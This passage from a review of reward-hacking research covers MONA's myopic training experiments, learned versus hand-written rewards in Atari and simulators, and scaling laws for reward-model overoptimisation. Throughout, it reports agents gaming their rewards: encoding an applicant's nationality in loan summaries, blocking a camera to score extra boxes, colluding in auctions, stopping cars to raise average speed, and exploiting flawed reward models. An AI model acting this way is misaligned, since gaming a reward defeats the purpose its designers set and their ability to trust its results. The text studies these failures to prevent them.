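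Whether this was a multi-step hack depends on the stage of training. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared its rewards with the agents' own. Early in ordinary RL, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the summary alone was enough to exploit an untrained decision-maker. The gap grew later because the agent had learned to write and read its summaries in a coordinated way. MONA blocked the early form too, because the reward still came only at the decision step.

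### Approval from a frozen model's results

The loan task is also the only direct test of what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the main experiment, a language model rated the summary. In a variant, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent's horizon was still one step.

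The hack returned, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decision. Because the frozen model had taken over the later step, the agent could not coordinate with its own later behaviour. It could still learn which summaries led the frozen model to the stored decision. Nationality predicted that decision perfectly, so summaries that conveyed nationality earned the most approval.

The result is relevant to a common shortcut in training language models, where developers score an intermediate step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it succeeds. Farquhar and colleagues list several such methods as unsuitable for MONA.

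This result comes from one task with one frozen model, and the variant changed the source of the score as well as its timing, so it does not show that seeing outcomes always makes approval worse. Studies with human approvers have found that hindsight has advantages for single-step problems such as flattery.

### An auction task with no difference

Farquhar and colleagues also report a language-model task that did not work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for every auction and earned the difference between that limit and the price it paid. By design, each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions.

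They expected ordinary RL agents to collude, each letting the other win cheaply when the other had the higher limit. MONA agents learn from one auction at a time, so they would have no reason to give up a win now for a cheap win later. As expected, the MONA agents bid up to their limits. The ordinary RL agents tried several ways of colluding and earned more while they colluded, but then settled into the same bidding as the MONA agents.

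Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning set-up, which had to handle two changing agents and much longer episodes. The result is not evidence against MONA, since there was no stable hack to prevent. But it does show that ordinary RL can fail to learn a hack even in a task designed to encourage it. Comparing MONA with ordinary RL is informative only when the ordinary RL agents hack.

### Camera Dropbox at different horizons

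The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, so they allow only a comparison of a short horizon with a full one. Camera Dropbox allows every horizon from 1 to 50. The hack in this task is to block the camera and push a second box into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, a method that calculates the best action for every position instead of finding it by trial and error. To build the approval, they wrote a corrected reward that gives +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They calculated the best policy for that reward, then set the approval for each move to the return that this policy would go on to collect. This *exact approval* is possible because the grid is tiny and the researchers could write down what they wanted.

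With exact approval and a one-step horizon, the agent learned the task but not the hack. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more of its starting positions.

The horizon at which hacking begins depends on how long the hack takes. In a modified version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Larger grids, up to 7 by 7, delayed both the hack and the honest solution but did not change the pattern. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps its shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

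### Approval with errors in it

Farquhar and colleagues imitated the mistakes of real approvers by adding random errors to the exact approval, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in the main test. These errors are large compared with the differences in approval between right and wrong moves. In the previous section's worked example, the first honest move scored 0.94 and the first move towards blocking the camera scored 0.91. If each score carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the wrong move scores higher about 47% of the time.

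A one-step agent has almost nothing else to guide it until it is next to the hole, so it failed more often as the errors grew. Longer horizons improved performance by bringing more of the actual rewards into each decision. Even with large errors, at least one horizon length gave good performance with no hacking.

That finding is less reassuring for a designer who has to choose the horizon. The researchers could identify a good horizon by counting the episodes in which two boxes went into the hole. MONA is meant for situations where nobody can recognise the hack, so a designer would see performance improve with a longer horizon but would not see when the hacking started.

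Very noisy approval can also be worse than none. When Farquhar and colleagues ran the same test with approval set to zero everywhere, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. In this grid world, the short horizon provides most of the protection against hacking, and approval mainly helps the agent solve the task.

### Neural networks, and an agent that already hacks

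Value iteration works only in very small worlds, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more practical method. They trained neural networks on the same task with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used trial-and-error algorithm. In the January 2025 version of the paper, they ran three trials each of ordinary RL and MONA, and for each plotted the trial with the highest observed reward. One of the three ordinary RL agents never learned to hack. In the revised version, they averaged ten trials of each, and ordinary RL still learned to hack while MONA learned the intended behaviour.

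MONA might succeed in these runs because approval steers the agent away from the camera so early that it never discovers the trick, or because the agent discovers the trick but training doesn't reinforce it. The difference matters for language models, which may already have a tendency to hack from earlier training.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works by steering the agent away from discovering the hack. They started training from a policy that already hacked in every episode. MONA removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning it from scratch took, with roughly the same result in all three trials. Steering cannot explain this result, because the agent had already discovered the hack.

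The agent had exact approval throughout, so the result shows that the incentives can undo an established hack when the approver is perfect. It provides little evidence about an approver that makes errors, or about a language model whose hacking has become a general habit.

### Replacing exact approval with classifiers

In March 2026, Heath ran a test in Camera Dropbox using approval from a trained model. This brings back the question of where the approval comes from, which the original experiments left out.

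Heath trained the two classifiers mentioned in the first section, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking, on moves sampled from episodes in the grid world. Both are logistic classifiers, simple models that turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and their inputs are the time step, the state of the grid and the action. The reward for a move is:

approval = P(intended) − P(hacking).

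A move with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 earns 0.5, and one with 0.2 and 0.7 earns −0.5. A step towards a box could belong to either plan, and it earns nothing if the classifiers give it 0.5 and 0.5. Exact approval, by contrast, rises with every step that brings the honest plan closer to completion. The formula can therefore separate honest moves from hacking moves but still give the agent little help in getting started.

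Heath varied the size of the training set for the classifiers, the agent's horizon (one step or four) and the length of training. Some runs used *calibration*, which adjusts a classifier's outputs so that, for example, about 70% of the moves it rates at 0.7 are intended behaviour. The best run used calibrated classifiers, a training set of 512 samples, a one-step horizon and 1,536 steps of PPO.

| | Ordinary RL | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
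|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Failure | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |
| Origin of the data | Released with the original code | Released with the original code | Heath's own run |

The failure rate in the last column is 100% minus the other two rates. No run with learned approval led to strong hacking. The main problem in these runs was that the agent did not complete the task.

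### Safety or failure to learn

Heath reports an average true return of −0.363 for the best learned approver. If each step lowers the return by 0.01, as in the original task, an agent that fails for all 50 steps of every episode scores −0.50, and one that always finishes honestly in 6 steps scores 0.94. The return of the agent with learned approval was therefore about a tenth of the way from −0.50 to 0.94.

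The agent also seems to have been slow when it succeeded. If the return and the success rate come from the same episodes, and the 88.1% that failed each scored −0.50, then the successful ones averaged about +0.65. That corresponds to roughly 35 steps to get one box into the hole on a 4-by-4 grid, far more than an agent that had learned the task would need.

This is unsurprising given how short the training run was. At 50 steps per episode, 1,536 steps is about 31 full episodes, and the reference agents trained for roughly 650 times as long. The hack is also harder than the honest task, because the agent has to block the camera and then push in two boxes. An agent that gets one box into the hole in only 12% of episodes would rarely complete the hack even if nothing discouraged it.

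Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers may have suppressed the hack, or they may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. Most configurations also had only one run, and the table shows the best of them, so another run with the same settings could give a noticeably different success rate.

Two further runs would help distinguish between the explanations. Training with ordinary RL for the same 1,536 steps would show whether hacking appears that early. If it doesn't, the absence of hacking under learned approval would not be evidence of safety. Training with learned approval for a million steps would show whether the agent eventually learns the task, the hack or neither. Heath compares a very short run with two very long ones, so a failure to learn is enough to explain the absence of hacking.

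The result does show a drawback. Good approval has to avoid rewarding the hack and also distinguish the ordinary moves that make progress from those that don't, and these classifiers did not make that distinction within the training they had.

### Labels that identify the hack

The second classifier needs examples of moves that are part of a hack, so a person or an automatic rule must be able to recognise the hack before training begins. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as working even when the approver cannot detect the undesired behaviour, so Heath's approver has information that MONA is supposed not to need.

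With such labels, a designer has simpler options, such as ordinary RL with a penalty whenever the classifier recognises the hack. This can fail too. Uesato and colleagues found that an agent learned to move blocks too gradually to trigger a tampering detector. But it is the natural alternative, so learned approval would have to outperform ordinary RL with the same labels to show that the short horizon adds something.

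The exact approval in the original grid world also relies on this knowledge, because it is calculated from the corrected reward, under which a second box is wrong. The language-model tasks come closer to the intended use. In the coding task, the judge checked only whether each test was valid and correct, so it would have given full marks to ten copies of an easy test. MONA still avoided the hack, even though the judge could not detect anything wrong with the first half of it.

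A classifier trained only on examples of good work would fit MONA's purpose better. It would score each move by how much it resembles intended behaviour, so nobody would have to list the hacks in advance. It might also classify an unfamiliar hack as good work, which is the most important error to measure when testing learned approval.

### Outcome dependence and loss of safety

According to Heath, the MONA paper conjectures in Appendix B.3 that safety "degrades monotonically" as approval depends more on outcomes. This means that each increase in that dependence makes the agent less safe or leaves its safety unchanged.

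Heath has turned a rough ordering into a strict rule. In the main text, Farquhar and colleagues list their six ways to construct approval "in roughly decreasing order of safety benefit", and say that more dependence on outcomes will lower safety "generally speaking and assuming perfect optimization". Appendix B.3, "No Guarantees", covers a different matter, the effect of lengthening the horizon. There they use the 91-point decision problem from the previous section as their main example, and warn that even simple claims about the horizon need strong assumptions.

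Heath's experiments would not test the strict rule in any case, because they mostly change how accurate the approval is, by adding errors or by replacing a calculation with a classifier. Accuracy is separate from dependence on outcomes. A perfectly accurate forecast of the agent's reward would approve the camera trick. A careless human who never looks at results would make many mistakes but have no systematic reason to favour the trick. Heath leaves the constructions that play out the rest of the episode to future work. The frozen-model variant of the loan task therefore remains the main evidence on outcome dependence, and it compares only two levels of it.

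### How far others have reproduced the results

Heath's study appears to be the only published attempt to reproduce any of the MONA experiments, and it confirms less than its table suggests. Heath reran the value-iteration version of Camera Dropbox, but the figures for ordinary RL and exact approval under PPO come from data that the original researchers released. Those figures show that the released data match the published claim, which is a weaker check than training new agents and getting the same result.

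Outside researchers can repeat the grid-world experiments because Farquhar and colleagues published the code. For the language-model tasks, they described the data, prompts and scoring rules and released sample transcripts, but they could not share some proprietary details of the training procedure. Another team would have to rebuild these tasks with a different training system and probably a different model. The starting model's tendencies affected what the agents tried in the loan task, so that team might first have to find a model that learns to hack under ordinary RL.

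## Hand-specified and learned rewards compared in games and simulators

Video games and simulators are far larger than Camera Dropbox but share its main advantage, which is that researchers can calculate the true objective. They can train one agent on a written rule and another on a learned reward, then score both against what the designers want. Before 2025, each study looked for flaws in only one kind of reward. Early studies treated the game's own score as the true objective, so only the learned reward could be wrong. Later work examined flawed written rules without a learned alternative. Research from 2025 tested both kinds of reward on the same tasks.

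### Agents that collect praise

Some of the earliest evidence comes from experiments in which people trained agents with rewards and punishments. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, and asked how heavily the agent should discount future rewards. Human trainers tended to give more reward than punishment. An agent that barely discounted the future could therefore gain more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal, which would end the rewards. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

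Suppose the goal is five moves away and the trainer gives +2 for each move towards it. Elsewhere, a loop of four moves earns +1, +1, +1 and −1. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, the route to the goal is worth about 9.8 and endless looping is worth about 51. An agent that counts only the next rating compares +2 with +1 and heads for the goal. None of these ratings looks unreasonable on its own. An agent can exploit them only when it adds them up over many steps, which is an argument for pairing approval with a short horizon, as MONA does.

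The trap also depends on the goal ending the episode. If the task continued and the trainer kept giving praise, the agent would lose nothing by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone (2013) examined this difference between tasks that end and tasks that go on indefinitely in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. They reported six further experiments in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), on how positive bias, discounting and episode endings relate to performance.

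### Learned rewards against the real score

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on a learned reward model with agents trained on the real reward, using eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the real reward from the agents that learned from comparisons between clips, and removed indirect clues to it, such as an episode ending when the robot falls over. Human contractors made the comparisons for some of these agents, while others learned from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward.

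On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward, but was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better than the real one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward model rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a real reward, which made the task easier to learn. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better than simulated ones because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

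The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the agents matched or came close to ordinary RL on Pong and BeamRider. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they needed more comparisons and learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and their labels usually worked as well as simulated ones or slightly less well. In the driving game Enduro, training on human labels led to better play than training on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Each human result comes from a single run.

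These tests scored agents by the real reward, so an agent trained on that reward could not, by definition, hack it. An agent trained on the learned reward could score higher only if the learned reward was easier to learn from. The results show what is lost when a learned reward replaces a good hand-specified one, but they don't show what happens when the hand-specified reward is bad.

Christiano and colleagues found one way that a learned reward fails when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of the agent's early play, so it captured only part of the real reward. As the agent changed, it reached situations that the comparisons did not cover.

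### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues looked at this failure more closely. They trained agents on nine games, starting each agent with recordings of an expert player. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 before training and the rest spread over 50 million steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the labels covered at most 340,000 steps, or about 0.7% of the agent's experience. Most runs used simulated labels.

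The table compares these agents' average scores with those of agents that had the same kind of demonstrations and the real game score as their reward.

| Game | Trained on learned reward | Trained on real score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
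| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better in two games and worse in seven, partly because comparisons do not show how much better one result is than another. A labeller who sees scores of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one who sees 10 and 100. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, the comparisons did not capture how much more the game awards for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies, so the agent stayed underwater and kept shooting.

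In their main test of reward hacking, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Using a finished reward model did not significantly help the agent learn in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed.

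The same reward models had already trained successful agents, so a good result with one agent did not make a model safe for the next. Ibarz and colleagues link the loopholes to timing. The learned reward generally tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

When labelling continued during training, hacking did not persist. Scores sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but the labeller then saw clips of the new hack and marked them down. The test favoured this remedy because the simulated labeller knew the real score and could not be fooled. Human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games.

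Consistent differences between the labellers' preferences and the game's score did more damage. In Pong and Breakout, people favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. People labelled clips throughout these runs, but more labels could not correct these problems because the labellers kept expressing the same preferences.

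### Flawed written rewards and more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examines the opposite case, in which a written reward has a known flaw. Pan and colleagues wrote nine such rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced the right measure with a different one, and some measured the right thing in too small an area. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulator.

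For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy.

The clearest example is a motorway junction where the agent controls some of the cars. The true objective is to minimise average journey time, but the hand-specified reward is average speed. Small networks merged their cars into traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway kept up their speed. This raised the average speed, even though the stopped cars made no progress.

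In the pandemic simulator, the agent raises or lowers restrictions each day. The hand-specified reward counted health and economic harm but left out the political damage from restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both average intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but caused political damage.

The insulin case is a more debatable example of hacking. The written reward measured health risk, while the true objective was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Overall, the larger networks' treatment cost more. Many designers would be happy with an agent that made patients healthier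 at a higher price, and whether this counts as a failure depends on which measure they call the true one.

Capability also varied in ways other than size. In the traffic simulator, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on one of the rewards led to over-optimisation.

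A designer could easily have mistaken most of these rewards for good ones, because the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most of the tasks, both early in training and at the end. The exception was the reward for average speed at the junction, which correlated negatively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted smaller agent. Every detector they tested did worse than chance, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

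Another remedy, usable with either kind of reward, is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of a trusted policy during training. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes one such method, which researchers tested in five environments, including one with a reward learned from human preferences. It worked better than the usual penalties on divergence. But its usefulness depends on how good the trusted policy is, because staying close to a poor one keeps the agent's performance poor, while loosening the limit allows reward hacking.

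### Adding a learned correction to a written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill released in October 2025 and have since revised, starts from the idea that a written reward may be wrong in only a few places. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the written reward and learns what to add to it:

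repaired reward = written reward + g.

The correction g is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the next state as input. Its output starts at zero. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current repaired reward, then collects episodes from the agent and from a *reference policy*, such as a rough imitation of human drivers. A labeller compares each of the agent's episodes with each of the reference policy's, and the method then trains g again on all the comparisons so far.

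The loss that training minimises has three parts:

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

The first part, L_pref, is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty for failing to predict the labeller's choices. Suppose the written reward gives the agent's episode 8 points and the reference episode 5, but the labeller prefers the reference. The predicted probability of that choice was about 5%. Subtracting 5 points from the agent's episode or adding 5 to the reference episode would raise it to 88%, so both corrections give the same L_pref.

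L⁻ leads the correction to lower the agent's episode rather than raise the reference episode. For pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly, it penalises the square of the correction to the preferred episode. Raising the reference episode by 5 points therefore adds 25 times the weight λ₂ to the loss, while lowering the agent's episode adds nothing. L⁺ covers the pairs that the written reward ranked correctly, and penalises corrections to both episodes. In the experiments, both weights were 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so they shrank as that number grew.

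Together, the two extra parts reflect an assumption that the written reward's harmful errors are mostly scores that are too high. Lowering a hack's score leaves the scores of all untried strategies unchanged, so the agent moves on to the next most promising one. Raising the reference policy's score would instead teach the agent to copy that policy, even though it may be mediocre.

### Three kinds of reward on the same tasks

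Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues had used and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. They reversed the roles in the insulin task, making cost the written reward and health the true objective.

| Task | True objective | Flaw in the written reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Water every tomato | A sprinkler square makes them all look watered | Waters only a few |
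| Traffic | Short journeys | Counts average speed | Imitates a few examples of human driving |
| Insulin | Low health risk | Counts financial cost | Imitates a few examples from a simple controller |
| Pandemic | Balance health, economic and political costs | Leaves out political cost | Imitates real governments' policies |

They compared PBRR with a reward learned entirely from preferences and with the written reward plus a simpler correction, each with and without a limit on how far the agent could move from the reference policy. They also trained an agent on the uncorrected written reward with such a limit. Every agent trained with the same algorithm over whole episodes, and the labeller always saw what had happened. Because timing and horizon were the same throughout, this comparison isolates the effect of the reward's source better than most, although the methods differed in which episodes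 the labeller saw.

The results use a scale on which the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. PBRR ended well above 0 on every task. Its main advantage was how few comparisons it needed:

| Task | Comparisons per round | Total after two rounds | PBRR at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 361 | 722 | Well above every alternative |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 | Level with the reward learned from scratch |
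| Insulin | 1,521 | 3,042 | Well above every alternative |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | 12,482 | Well above every alternative |

By the end, some of the alternatives had caught up on some tasks, but none had surpassed it. Their performance also tended to rise and fall from round to round. This is a serious problem in practice because a designer who cannot measure the true objective does not know which round to stop at.

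These results came from three runs per method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more, most of them shorter. PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR in any round after labelling began.

The tomato task shows why the other methods struggled. After about 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch correctly reflected that episodes with more visits to tomatoes were better. It therefore rewarded every visit, while the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The robot stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly, a new hack that the written reward did not allow.

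The simpler correction, which used the ordinary preference loss, failed differently. It mostly compared the agent's own episodes with each other. At first, all of these episodes headed for the sprinkler, and the labeller preferred those that watered more of the three tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the value of that route, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. A written reward that leads to a hack can therefore be a poor starting point, because the hack limits which behaviour the labeller sees. Comparing the agent with a reference policy avoids this problem.

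The reference policy does not have to be good. An untrained network that acted at random worked almost as well, probably because its episodes also look different from the agent's. The written reward matters more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random function in the tomato task, the method did not reach near-optimal performance. They recommend learning from scratch if no informative written reward is available. The method assumes that the written reward is not too harsh anywhere. It could still repair rewards that broke this assumption, but in the tomato task this took more comparisons.

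A repaired reward can also be over-optimised. New agents trained on the finished rewards for traffic, insulin and the pandemic did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With much longer training, performance did not decline in traffic and improved in the pandemic simulator, but it got worse in the insulin task. As with the frozen models in Atari, a reward that worked during the training that produced it could fail when optimised further.

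In theory, the method guarantees only that the agent will do at least as well as the reference policy, given unlimited, error-free comparisons and once the agent's behaviour has stopped changing. If the agent finds a strategy that beats the reference policy and the written reward already ranks the two correctly, the method makes no further changes, even if a third strategy is better than both.

### What simulated preferences leave out

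A program, rather than a person, labelled the comparisons in these experiments. It calculated the true reward of each episode and chose between episodes with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, designers would need people who can make these judgements. An insulin episode covers 20 days of treatment in 5,760 five-minute steps, and the researchers cut it into three parts for comparison. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person can label 750 pairs of 1.7-second clips an hour. Even at that speed, labelling one round of the pandemic task would take more than eight hours, and whole histories of restrictions would take far longer to compare than short clips.

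Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used long episodes partly because earlier research found that the total reward in a short clip poorly predicts which clip people prefer. They also tested noisier labels in the tomato task. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but doubling the noise setting made the results worse. At the doubled setting, a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

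The program's errors were random, not systematic. In the tomato task, the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. The program had access to the tomatoes' true state and rated the hack lower from the first round. A person who saw only what the robot sees might have preferred the sprinkler every time, and the correction learned from those preferences would then have preserved the hack.

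## How learned reward models fail as optimisation against them increases

A video game has a real score that researchers can compare with a learned reward, but a chatbot does not. Collecting enough human ratings to track a chatbot's quality throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model from comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

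The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the proxies that imitated it had between 3 million and 3 billion. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. The other was *best-of-n selection*, which generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model.

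One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for one question are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

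### Two curves and their peaks

The average gold score rises, reaches a peak and then falls. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and let the original model's average gold score be 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down, and log is the natural logarithm. Each method has its own α and β.

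Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is βe^(α/β − 1).

The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for RL. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n, so the table also gives the number of answers needed.

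| KL divergence | d | Answers needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | About 150 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | About 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10 | Out of reach | – | 0.24 |

With these values, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4 and RL at about 16.4, although both peaks are about 1 point high. RL also needed far more divergence than best-of-n in the experiments for the same change in gold score. Divergence is therefore useful for measuring progress within one method, but not for comparing how hard two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

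They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula cannot be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore still raises true quality on average, though only by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

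Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers in that data are usually better, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. On this interpretation, noise limits α, and answers unlike those in the training data produce β.

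Real labellers can also prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. The experiment leaves out this source of error because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition.

### The effect of model size, data and a KL penalty

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and in RL, α was nearly the same at every size. A small change in β can move the RL peak a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a divergence of about 16 to about 55 and raises its height from 1.0 to 1.5.

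Training the proxies on more comparisons also improved the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely outperformed guessing, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did.

The size of the language model being trained mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks exploited several flawed hand-written rewards more. The results are hard to compare because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and used a different kind of task.

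Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, but it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Stopping training earlier would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings, and later work has found a variant of the penalty that does better.

### Retraining the reward model on current behaviour

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate that splitting training over a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k.

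In the example, one long run to d = 10 ends with a gold score of 0.24. Four rounds of 2.5, each with a new reward model, add about 0.93 per round, for a total of 3.7. This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it and expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Retraining also does not reduce the losses from noise.

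The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues support the general idea, except where the labellers' own preferences were at fault.

### How much divergence the data supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer should let a model move from its starting point, given the amount of preference data. They conclude that with M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

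√(the smaller of log M and K).

In this argument, post-training is a selection problem. If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. A modest improvement therefore requires far more candidates.

The data and the divergence limit each cap how many candidates the model can effectively choose from, and the smaller cap determines the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in this simplified setting, give no information about any others. Choosing the best of n answers produces a divergence of at most log n, so a limit of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers.

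The divergence limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the limit by only log 2, or about 0.69, and 500 times as much data justifies raising it by about 6.2. The formula gives only the increase, not the right limit for a particular reward model. That limit also depends on how well comparisons made for one prompt apply to others, which the theory represents with a single number.

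To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

A curve in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant for that proxy. The difference was significant for the larger proxies trained on error-free labels. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

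These experiments measured the height of the peak, so the advice about the divergence limit rests mainly on the theory. They used best-of-n selection and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and RL training to future work.

### Which flaw a policy finds

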